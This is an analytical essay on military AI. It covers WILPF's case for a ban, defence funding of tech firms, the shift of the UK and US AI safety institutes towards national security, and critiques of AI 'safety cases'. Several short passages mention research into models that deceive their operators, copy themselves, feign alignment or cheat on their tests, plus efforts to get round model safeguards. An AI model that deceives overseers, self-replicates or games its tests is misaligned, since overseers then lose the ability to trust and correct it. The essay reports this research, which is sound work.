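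The theory is hard to test because governments might buy drones for other reasons, such as their low cost or fear of a neighbour that has them. But it helps explain why "emotional" is an insult in defence debates, and why Acheson opens the case against military AI by defending emotion.

WILPF also disputes what security is. Acheson calls the belief that only armies, police, prisons and borders keep people safe "weaponised security", and says that in practice these protect the state and its better-off citizens. The alternative, "collective care", means moving money from armies and police to housing, education, jobs, food and the environment. Conway, writing for the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy, similarly measures security by whether an ordinary person has a safe home, healthy food, schooling and affordable health care.

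Feminists also ask who military AI hurts. Acheson expects rich countries to use it against poor ones, and governments to use it against their own poor. In *AI warfare and power*, Marriage argues that the race narrative, by presenting AI as a contest between powerful states, draws attention away from places such as Yemen, Pakistan and Palestine, where armies test the technology.

Not all feminists who share this analysis reach WILPF's conclusion. Conway wrote about masculinity, racism and imperialism in much the same terms, but proposed a ban on killer robots, a near-ban on facial recognition in policing and war, and moving money out of defence. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) covers some of the same dangers but only addresses autonomous weapons. The feminist premises support strict limits on AI that selects people, but WILPF's call for a total ban comes mainly from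 its opposition to war.

### Following the money

Acheson next argues that companies make money by selling the same technology for different kinds of coercion. The main example is Anduril, an American company that began in 2017 with AI-enabled surveillance for military bases. It went on to build watchtowers on the Mexican border, then surveillance and attack drones, and has announced a billion-dollar weapons factory. In Britain, Faculty AI worked with the government on health and education and is also developing AI for military drones. These examples show how easily a supplier can move between markets, though two companies are too few to establish a general pattern.

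Acheson also writes that venture capital firms reportedly put nearly $100 billion into military technology startups from 2021 through 2023. The figure comes from González's *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a 2024 report for Brown University's Costs of War project. The word "reportedly" suggests that González was repeating someone else's count. The figure is consistent with the roughly $130 billion since 2021 that Schwarz (2024) gives in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, which covers a period about a year longer. Both totals include military technology other than AI, and both depend on which startups count as military, since many also sell to civilians.

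The second figure is about $28 billion in military contracts for Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet from 2018 to 2022. It comes from *Militaries, Intelligence Agencies, and Law Enforcement Dominate U.S. and U.K. Government Purchasing* (Poulson, 2022), a study for the research group Tech Inquiry. Poulson estimated the figure because the government keeps some of the largest contracts out of its public database. Four contracts account for about $23 billion of the total.

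| Contract | Published value | Poulson's estimate for the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing for US intelligence agencies | "tens of billions" over 15 years | $6.0 billion |
| Cloud computing for the Pentagon | up to $9 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Cloud computing for the National Security Agency | up to $10 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Augmented-reality goggles for the US Army | up to $22 billion | $5.0 billion |

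When Poulson wrote, the Pentagon had not yet awarded its cloud contract, and the Army had committed only $397 million to the goggles. Poulson explains this and considers the estimates conservative. Acheson is less careful, writing that the companies "were awarded" the money "from government military budgets". The total covers all their US federal awards, more than 98 percent of which came from military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. Most of it is for cloud computing, which armies need for email and payroll as well as AI. The figure is good evidence that these companies have a large stake in defence, but not of how much they earn from military AI.

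In October 2025 WILPF built on the argument about profit by demanding changes to government budgets. *Promoting Peace Means Moving Money Away From AI* (Varella, 2025) reports that the United States had approved a military budget of $1 trillion, including $13.4 billion for AI systems. France planned to invest €2 billion in military AI by 2030, and Britain was spending £4 billion on autonomous systems. Varella wants governments to move this money to schools, health care and repairing the environment.

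By those figures, AI takes about 1.3 percent of the American military budget, so cancelling all of it would leave almost everything WILPF objects to in place. The $13.4 billion is more than seven times the Pentagon's 2024 request for AI, so it probably covers autonomous vehicles as well as software. Varella is more convincing on how governments defend the spending. The United States points to China, while China and Russia point to the United States and NATO, and each government uses its rivals' budgets to justify its own.

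### Anders's expanding machine

Acheson adds that AI would spread even without greedy companies, because expansion is in its nature. The idea comes from Schwarz, who quotes the philosopher Günther Anders: "Every machine is expansionistic, that is to say, imperialistic". Anders wrote this in *Wir Eichmannsöhne* ("We Sons of Eichmann"), an open letter to the son of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the deportation of Jews to death camps. Anders thought a machine works properly only if everything around it meets the machine's standards, so its users have to keep bringing more of the world under its control.

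Schwarz gives the example of self-driving cars, which in theory would work perfectly if every pedestrian and object carried a sensor. In the same way, a targeting system works better with more phones to track and more databases to search. Once officers rely on it, they look for other places to use it and no longer ask whether to use it at all. Schwarz expects them to move from recognising known targets to "discovering" new ones in other countries, which would spread suspicion and make conflicts worse.

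This is persuasive as a description of what tends to happen, but it isn't a law of nature. People, not machines, extend empires, and they can decide not to. Google kept its ban on weapons work for more than six years after its employees protested, though it eventually dropped the ban.

Schwarz also doubts whether anyone can govern military AI, because the technology changes too fast. Drones reportedly need updates every six to twelve weeks to stay effective, and Schwarz thinks AI systems will need them more often. A substantial update can break something that worked before, so testers should check each one. If a check takes four months and the army updates its software every two, soldiers will be using the third version by the time testers finish with the first. Regulators have the same problem, since they can see where the limits should be only after a system is in use.

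The other doubt is about investors. Nearly nine in ten startups fail, so venture capitalists need enormous, quick returns from the few that succeed. That gives them reason to exaggerate what the startups' products can do and to press armies to buy faster and take more risks. They also lobby, and hire former officers and officials. Traditional arms companies do too, but Schwarz thinks the startups' habit of failing and trying again is especially dangerous in weapons.

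Schwarz argues that governments must be willing to do without AI where the risks exceed the benefits, and should pay more attention to "when and how not to use AI systems", but doesn't conclude that armies should give it up altogether. Acheson uses this analysis to support a much broader ban than Schwarz proposes.

### Too weak to regulate, strong enough to ban?

WILPF goes further because, it argues, "governance is insufficient in the face of the profits and power" at stake. *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond* (Acheson, 2025), which extends the demand to police use of AI, cites the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The talks began in 2014, and most countries came to favour a treaty. But the talks require consensus, and a handful of states, including Russia, Israel and the United States, have blocked progress.

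This discouraging record also counts against a ban, which is itself a form of governance. Companies and states that are too powerful to regulate are presumably too powerful to hold to a ban. Acheson's answer is to move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. That would make a treaty easier to adopt, but it wouldn't make the holdouts sign it.

A total ban has one practical advantage, which is that nobody would need to argue about whether an officer had enough control over a strike. But it would be very hard to verify, because inspectors can't find out whether a staff officer has used a chatbot to plan an attack as easily as they can count missiles.

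### Ukraine, supply lines and field hospitals

WILPF wants states to stop using military AI themselves as well as to negotiate a global ban, and it makes no exception for self-defence. Ukraine is the hardest case for this position. It has fewer people than Russia, and drones can make up for some of the soldiers it lacks. Ukraine might lose little under a global ban that both sides obeyed. But if it gave up AI first, it would have to trust Russia to follow, and Russia has helped to block even a narrower treaty. Acheson mentions Ukraine mainly as an example of the harm these technologies do.

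WILPF's broader writing does offer a partial answer. Acheson wants people to unlearn the belief that security requires weapons, and to remove the causes of violence before it starts. This programme is meant to prevent wars and offers little to a country already invaded. Varella's point about budgets is more useful. Nearly every government says it arms in self-defence, so a treaty that exempted self-defence would exempt almost everyone. That is a problem for anyone who wants a narrower ban, but it doesn't show how Ukrainians could stop an attack.

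The ban would also cover military uses of AI that do not involve selecting targets. Acheson mentions supply chains only in passing, in a discussion of privacy, and makes no exception for medicine. *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, from the European think tank ECDPM, argues that responsible use of AI could improve early warning, help armies reduce harm to civilians and speed up the response to crises. At a UN event in October 2025, Acheson replied to such claims that there is so far no evidence of the benefits, "just assertions", while the harm is well known (*Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, Acheson, 2025).

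That is a reasonable answer to armies that promise more precise bombing, since they have published little evidence for it. It is less convincing about logistics and medicine, where civilians already use similar tools. WILPF could still object to the logistics tools, because moving fuel and ammunition faster also helps an army invade faster. It is harder to see how denying army surgeons the software that civilian hospitals use would help peace, especially when their patients may include prisoners and wounded children.

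## How AI safety institutes moved towards national security

WILPF wants governments to give up military AI altogether. Britain and the United States have instead built public bodies to test advanced models, and these bodies now work with defence and intelligence agencies. The AI Now Institute and other critics say officials have narrowed safety to national security. This charge is easier to check than most because both governments published the institutes' tasks before and after renaming the institutes.

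### Britain's plan in 2023

Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Fourteen months later, Chuck Schumer made the same comparison about a Chinese company.

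Officials listed four areas for early tests. They planned to check whether a model could help malicious people with cybercrime, biological or chemical weapons, or large disinformation campaigns, and to study harm to society, including biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy. They would also try to break the safeguards companies put on their models and look for signs that people might lose control of a model, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

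Bias was part of this plan. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Sunak promised that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, mentioned tools to check training data for bias. In an early progress report, the AI Safety Institute said it had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

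But the plan also involved national security. Ministers wrote in 2023 that the institute would draw on specialists from the defence and national security community. They also argued that only governments could run some tests, because the testers would need "very sensitive knowledge".

### The renaming in Munich

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. Its scientists would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess "the dual-use scientific capabilities" of the most advanced models. These are abilities, in chemistry for example, that could serve research or weapons.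 A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on subjects including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The UK government also said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent that this was deeply concerning. The government had promised to tackle a range of harms through its AI safety institute, and Birtwistle couldn't tell whether it still had any plan to tackle them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI.

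Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, he argued that security and transparency support each other. He said that if the government ignored the data that companies used to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

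Both wanted the institute to keep its other tasks, but neither objected to the work on weapons or crime. This is a much milder position than WILPF's.

### "Never been priorities"

The government first replied that little had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected what the team had "always focussed on". A department spokesperson told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

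That claim is wrong about the published plan, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under "Evaluation priorities". It may be more accurate about ministers' intentions. In its introduction to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK government had already said that existing work elsewhere was the best way to deal with bias and misinformation, although that document was about the summit's agenda, not the institute's.

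Kyle also replied that others would do the work on bias. In a letter on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, he said his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly (Kyle, 2025).

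Dividing the work this way is reasonable, since a scientist who can judge whether a model understands nerve agents isn't necessarily the right person to judge whether it treats job applicants fairly. But the institute had early access to the most advanced models, which Kyle's alternatives may not have had. If nobody with that access looks for bias, the public may learn about it only after millions of people have started using the model.

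The arrangement also depended on the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government broke up in July 2026. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the culture department took over policy on misinformation and disinformation. The fact sheet doesn't name a department for bias in AI. Some official may well be responsible for it, but Kyle's letter is no longer a reliable guide to who that is.

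### The American institute before and after Trump

The US institute prioritised national security before Britain's changed its name. The Biden administration placed the US institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In slides from June 2024, NIST (2024) described the institute's initial focus as capabilities that "could pose a threat to national security". According to NIST's summary of Biden's later national security memorandum on AI, he told the institute to coordinate with other agencies on classified tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

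On 20 November 2024 the institute announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The members would work together to develop tests and assess models in areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

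The Trump administration inherited the defence links that Biden's officials had built. Most of what it removed was language about fairness. In March 2025, NIST sent new instructions to outside scientists who worked with the institute. *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The instructions also no longer mentioned tools for tracing where content came from or labelling AI-generated material, according to a WIRED report carried in EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*.

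In WILPF's submission to the UN, Acheson objected to this change, so the complaint was about the American institute and about bias. The instructions went to research partners, so they are evidence of the government's priorities but don't prove that the institute's own staff stopped any particular test.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". But his own plan also focused heavily on national security. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' AI, and work with the Defense Department and the intelligence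 agencies.

Lutnick also gave CAISI jobs that have little to do with safety in any sense: assessing the state of international AI competition, resisting other countries' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

Some supporters of AI safety legislation saw the announcement as good news. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. They had some reason to be relieved at the time, since an administration so hostile to regulation might have closed the institute.

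In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The name can evidently change while the work stays the same, so the lists of tasks are better evidence of what the institute does than its names.

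### What each institute dropped, kept and added

| Risk | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Dropped | Fairness dropped, "ideological bias" added |
| Misinformation | No longer a headline priority, but research on persuasion continues | Work on labelling AI content dropped, foreign influence added |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept | Kept |
| Cyberattack | Kept | Kept |
| Crime | Expanded, with a new team | Not a named priority |
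| Loss of control | Kept | Not named in the 2025 remit, though related research continues |

The critics are right about bias, which both governments deliberately took out of their instructions. The critics are only partly right about misinformation, because the AI Security Institute has since published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, a subject in the 2023 plan.

The British record doesn't support the broader claim that only national security remains. The government gave the institute more work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are crimes against individuals. The institute's current mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which could cover almost any AI risk.

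Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, argues in Opinio Juris that both institutes "now focus only on security risks". Rachovitsa defines AI security as the protection of models and infrastructure from outside threats. But testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen falls outside that definition, because it protects people from the model's users. The British government caused some of this confusion. In 2023 it defined "AI security" much as Rachovitsa does, but by 2025 Kyle was using "security" to mean protecting the country from people who misuse AI.

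Rachovitsa's better evidence is in small changes of wording. The British institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials, and stopped referring to "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability". The move to "resilience" suggests a shift in focus from what AI does to people to how people should learn to cope with it.

*AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry by an analyst at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is weak evidence against the critics. It presents the renaming as a broadening of the mandate to include cyber threats and hostile uses of AI, but the 2023 plan already covered both. It also leaves out the exclusion of bias and puts the renaming in January instead of February.

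The word "safety" also became less popular abroad. According to Rachovitsa, the United States and Britain proposed a new name for the international network of AI safety institutes, but the other members refused. The director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The members later accepted a name without "safety" in it, and by 2026 NIST was listing work by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

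### Testing China's models

Unlike the British institute, the American one took on an open role in the contest with China. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. Four are spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad to support American AI, protecting it from adversaries, and tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China". Only the remaining one, the secure deployment of American AI, comes close to the institute's 2023 aims.

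CAISI has put this into practice by reporting on Chinese models. According to NIST, it first evaluated several from DeepSeek, then DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and then GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai over the summer. It also tested whether DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims, so its work still includes studying political bias when that bias favors the Chinese government.

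There are good reasons to examine these models. Anyone can download them, American companies do, and few private buyers could find a hidden backdoor, which would be a real danger. But CAISI is also supposed to help American AI win customers overseas, so it has an interest in finding that Chinese models are worse. In its March slides, CAISI says that one of its tools shows "how much more vulnerable P.R.C. models are" to attackers who try to hijack AI agents. The finding may well be correct, but it would be more credible from a body that wasn't also promoting American AI.

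Britain's AI Security Institute has tested some of the same models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had roughly the cyber skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The finding doesn't confirm the American result, because it doesn't measure how easily someone can hijack the models, but it shows that a government can study Chinese AI without presenting the work as part of a race.

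CAISI treats American companies more discreetly than Chinese ones. Its agreements with the leading American labs give it privileged access to models before and after release, and provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results" to improve safeguards. Companies would probably not hand over unreleased models without confidentiality. But if officials publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models and not those of American models, readers will get a distorted picture even if every published finding is true.

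### Why some tests are secret

Officials have a practical reason for working with defence scientists. If a model gives a tester two pages of instructions for making a nerve agent, somebody has to judge whether those instructions would work. The best-qualified people are at places like Dstl, and they can't explain their verdict in public without helping the next person who tries to make one. Britain gave this reason for government testing in 2023, long before the renaming, and it's a strong answer to anyone who treats every link with a defence laboratory as a sign of militarism.

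CAISSI and Scale AI developed a benchmark, or standardised test, that shows how much can be done without classified knowledge. Scale's researchers wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and tried them on roughly 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about two thirds. Models that recognised a question as risky usually answered it anyway. Scale publishes the overall results but withholds the data so that developers can't train their models to pass.

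However, secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how carefully the institute runs its tests. The 2023 plan promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and said the institute would make its work available to the world. In Munich, Kyle said of the institute's tests of models from all countries that "we can't discuss these results publicly", though Britain would share them with allies. The institute does publish a good deal of other research, so the problem is worst for the national security tests, which matter most to the critics.

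### Risks from the models themselves

Kyle also said that the institute would keep studying failures of the models. He wrote in the letter to Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and he said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Loss of control had been one of the four priorities in the 2023 plan.

In that plan, the UK government warned that overseers might no longer be able to restrain increasingly capable, autonomous models. The abilities involved could appear unexpectedly. Officials also considered tracking whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, which might lead to rapid advances.

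In the Munich speech, Kyle listed threats to human control among the institute's subjects, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. He also expected new risks from AI agents that complete tasks with little human instruction.

The OECD entry, updated in July 2026, lists the institute's research subjects, including "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The entry is unreliable about the renaming, but it is some evidence that this work continued.

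Loss of control is a safety problem in the engineering sense because the AI system itself causes the harm. Kyle kept it in the remit of the institute he had just renamed to include the word "security". This is evidence against the claim that the institute now deals only with hostile states and criminals, but a minister's promise is weaker evidence than published test results would be.

Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks" didn't mention loss of control, and Rachovitsa objects that the phrase makes every other risk sound hypothetical. But CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat on their tests, and its successor has issued advice on preparing for incidents while companies train and evaluate models. The research on cheating is relevant to control, even though the remit doesn't mention it, because an agent that cheats to get a higher score is doing something its testers didn't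 want.

### AI Now's "clean chit"

The AI Now Institute's statement on the British renaming doesn't mention bias, though it is often cited alongside the complaints about bias. Khlaaf (2025) begins with the partnership with Dstl, which she says "heralds" a government turn towards using advanced AI in defence and national security. She notes that major AI companies had recently announced plans to use their models this way. She argues that these models have security flaws, and that an adversary could extract sensitive data that developers may have used to train them.

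Khlaaf welcomes the signs that the institute might investigate these risks, and she doesn't ask it to stay away from defence. But she worries that it would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and so give the systems "a clean chit" (a certificate that nothing wrong was found) "before they are ready". She writes that the flaws are hard to fix or patch, and that the systems need independent evaluation to the standard of safety-critical engineering, "insulated from industry partnerships". In her view, leaders who press on regardless risk undermining the national security they mean to protect, and the supposed benefits of AI can't justify that risk.

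Khlaaf's prediction that the partnership would lead the institute to test or approve AI for British forces goes further than the official texts. Kyle described the work with Dstl only as an assessment of what advanced models could do in the wrong hands. The published record since then neither confirms the prediction nor rules it out.

The 2023 plan also states that the institute would not designate any AI system as "safe" and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. This rule is sensible, but it binds only the institute. A company can still tell an army that the government has tested its model, and the army may take this as approval.

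Khlaaf's warning is strongest on independence from industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute can't legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. They still consider it highly effective, and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. An institute that depends on companies for access has a reason not to upset them. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

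The ties are even closer in the United States. Scale AI helped write the government's chemistry test while doing business with AI developers and the Pentagon. Officials chose the subject, and Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government must make the final judgement about risk. This provides some protection, but less insulation than Khlaaf asked for.

The British government depends on AI companies but has still spoken publicly about weaknesses in their models. In Munich, Kyle said every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards. But he didn't name the models, so this is weak evidence that officials would publicly criticise a particular company.

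### Threats to the state and the state's own weapons

Much of this dispute confuses two kinds of testing. An institute can test whether a terrorist could use a chatbot to make a nerve agent, which is a threat to the country, or whether the country's own targeting software would mistake a van full of farm labourers for fighters. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, because its refusal to explain nerve agents does not show how well it reads drone footage.

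Nearly everything the two institutes have announced is about threats. The British institute helped to issue the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026). Despite its title, the announcement concerns protection against AI rather than military use of it. The other named bodies were civilian departments and the National Cyber Security Centre, not the Ministry of Defence.

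The American documents are more ambiguous. TRAINS covers "conventional military capabilities", which could mean checking whether a model would help an enemy build missiles or whether it would help American forces plan an attack. NIST says the taskforce also aims to give its findings to the national security community "for use in their mission space", which could include offensive missions.

In cyber operations, one result can serve both kinds of testing. If testers find that a model is unusually good at breaking into software, defenders learn what to guard against, and the NSA learns of a tool it might want for its own spying. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency took a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme in August 2026, and that its deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which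 companies had joined. This does not prove that the NSA uses safety tests to choose its tools, but outsiders could not easily find out if it did.

CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI before the government buys it. The Pentagon takes part in TRAINS, but it isn't on NIST's March 2026 list of bodies with such agreements.

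Armed forces mostly test their own weapons. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Britain has joined and the United States has not, requires members to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, but doesn't require them to publish the results. The public therefore learns about such tests mainly when a government chooses to release information or a journalist investigates a strike.

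A bipartisan Senate bill aims to make the Pentagon watch its commercial AI more closely. It would direct the defence secretary to create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill would leave oversight with the Pentagon, which Hegseth has told to treat testing as a possible obstacle to speed.

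## How safety testing can make military AI look acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West make the most detailed version of the charge that safety testing lends military AI legitimacy. Armies and nuclear regulators had strict methods for judging dangerous machines long before AI companies published safety frameworks. The paper argues that AI developers have kept the vocabulary of those methods but dropped most of the substance. An officer who hears that a model has a "safety case" may assume that it meets the standard for an aircraft, even though nobody has tested it for the officer's purpose.

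### What a safety case has to prove

Society, rather than safety engineers, decides through legislators and regulators how much risk it will tolerate from a technology. That decision sets a risk threshold, above which nobody may use a system without further safeguards. Engineers then work out how a specific system doing a specific job could cause harm, for example by imagining an accident and tracing the faults that could lead to it. Finally, they write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They also look for reasons to doubt their argument, which they call defeaters, and try to answer them. Regulators often rely on the safety case when they decide whether to approve a system.

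Khlaaf and Myers West illustrate thresholds with a table of safety integrity levels, which limit how often a protective system may fail when needed. For example, a device might stop a missile battery from firing at friendly aircraft. Each time the battery is about to fire at one, engineers count a "demand" on the device, and they count a failure if the device doesn't block the launch.

| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Expected failures in 1,000 demands |
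|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1 to 1 |
| 4 (strictest) | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.01 to 0.1 |

At the weakest level, the device could let the battery fire at up to 100 friendly aircraft in 1,000 demands. The strictest level allows at most one such failure in 10,000 demands.

The strict levels are also much harder to demonstrate. To be 95 percent confident that the device is within the limit for level 1, testers need about 29 trials in a row without a failure. For level 4 they need about 30,000, in conditions like those the device will face in use. A perfect score on a 600-question exam would be too little evidence for level 3, let alone level 4, even if the questions were about the right job.

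Lavender's reported error rate of about 10 percent would put it at the very bottom of the table. The comparison is loose, because the levels are for protective equipment, while Lavender picks out people to attack. Khlaaf and Myers West don't say which level a targeting tool should reach.

### Who decides how many deaths are acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West take their idea of a threshold from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later tried to commercialize nuclear power. Starr thought experts should estimate a risk and then leave the public's representatives to decide whether to accept it. He considered it a mark of an autocratic society if experts made that decision as well.

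He also distinguished between societal and individual ways of valuing harm. Suppose one accident disables one person for a year, and another disables 365 people for a day each. A purely societal system adds up the days and treats the accidents as equally bad. An individual system gives more weight to each additional day the same person suffers, so it treats the first accident as worse. Engineers now use the terms a little differently. Individual risk is one person's chance of dying in a year, and societal risk is the chance of an accident that kills many people at once.

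The individual measure matters in war because averages can hide who is in danger. If 1,000 people in a region of a million live beside a suspected militant base, and an army's software exposes each of them to a one percent chance of being killed by mistake in a year, about ten will die. Averaged over the region, that is one death per 100,000 people, which sounds modest, but the risk to those living beside the base is a thousand times higher.

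Starr believed that armies and autocracies rely too heavily on the societal view, while democracies mix the two. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that an AI policy built around national advantage moves the United States towards autocratic standards. That conclusion goes too far, because an elected government can make a reckless choice and still be democratic. The 2026 instruction to the Pentagon to treat testing as a possible obstacle came from a cabinet member, Pete Hegseth. Khlaaf and Myers West make a better point when they say there has been no public debate about how many wrongful deaths a military AI system should be allowed to cause.

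Starr did propose numerical limits for nuclear power, which Khlaaf and Myers West quote in a footnote: an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, and a design target of 10⁻⁸, or 0.1 deaths. The second conversion is wrong, because 10⁻⁸ times a million is 0.01. The same figure appears in the abstract of Starr (1981), *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, so the mistake did not originate with Khlaaf and Myers West. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, also give the target as 10⁻⁸, so the exponent is evidently right. The target therefore allows one death every hundred years in a city of a million people, rather than one every ten years.

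Khlaaf and Myers West also oversimplify the history. They write that nuclear researchers devised the first risk analyses at the height of the Cold War and that these "cemented" accepted thresholds. But according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of ordinary American power reactors until October 1975. Regulators had been licensing plants without directly answering how safe was safe enough. The push for numerical goals came mainly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the commission didn't issue its final policy until 1986.

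In the meantime, experts disagreed widely. In a RAND Corporation review of about 90 proposed criteria, Solomon and Nelson found that proposals for the risk to a person living near a reactor ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, the same gap as between Starr's own target and limit. Solomon and Nelson thought a gap that large might cancel out the benefit of having a number.

The later history supports Khlaaf and Myers West more. The NRC's *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* records two public workshops in 1981, followed by public comments and four public meetings in 1982, which shows that a government can involve the public in setting a safety threshold. The country had run reactors for decades without a threshold, but early nuclear regulators made up for their ignorance with pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection. A Pentagon official could cite those decades to argue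 that armies should be free to use AI before a threshold exists, but an army that followed the regulators' example would keep AI away from dangerous jobs until it knew more.

The nuclear precedent fits war badly in another way. Starr wanted people near a power station to receive local benefits in return for the risk, and those people could also vote. If Americans debated how many foreign civilians a targeting tool might wrongly kill, those civilians would have no vote and no compensation. Khlaaf and Myers West recognise that somebody must decide "to whom safety is afforded", but they don't explain how foreign civilians would influence that decision.

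### Old terms, new meanings

Khlaaf and Myers West object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". In Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, developers use a safety case to help set a target for how well a model should resist misuse. They argue that this is backwards because a safety case is supposed to prove that a system meets a target somebody else has set. Other companies' safety cases are meant to show that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", but the companies don't define a catastrophe or say how unlikely it has to be.

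The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity it means staging an attack on an organisation to see whether its staff notice and respond. AI developers use it to mean trying to provoke a model into giving harmful answers, which they then train it not to give. This is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the model will misread a faint radio signal.

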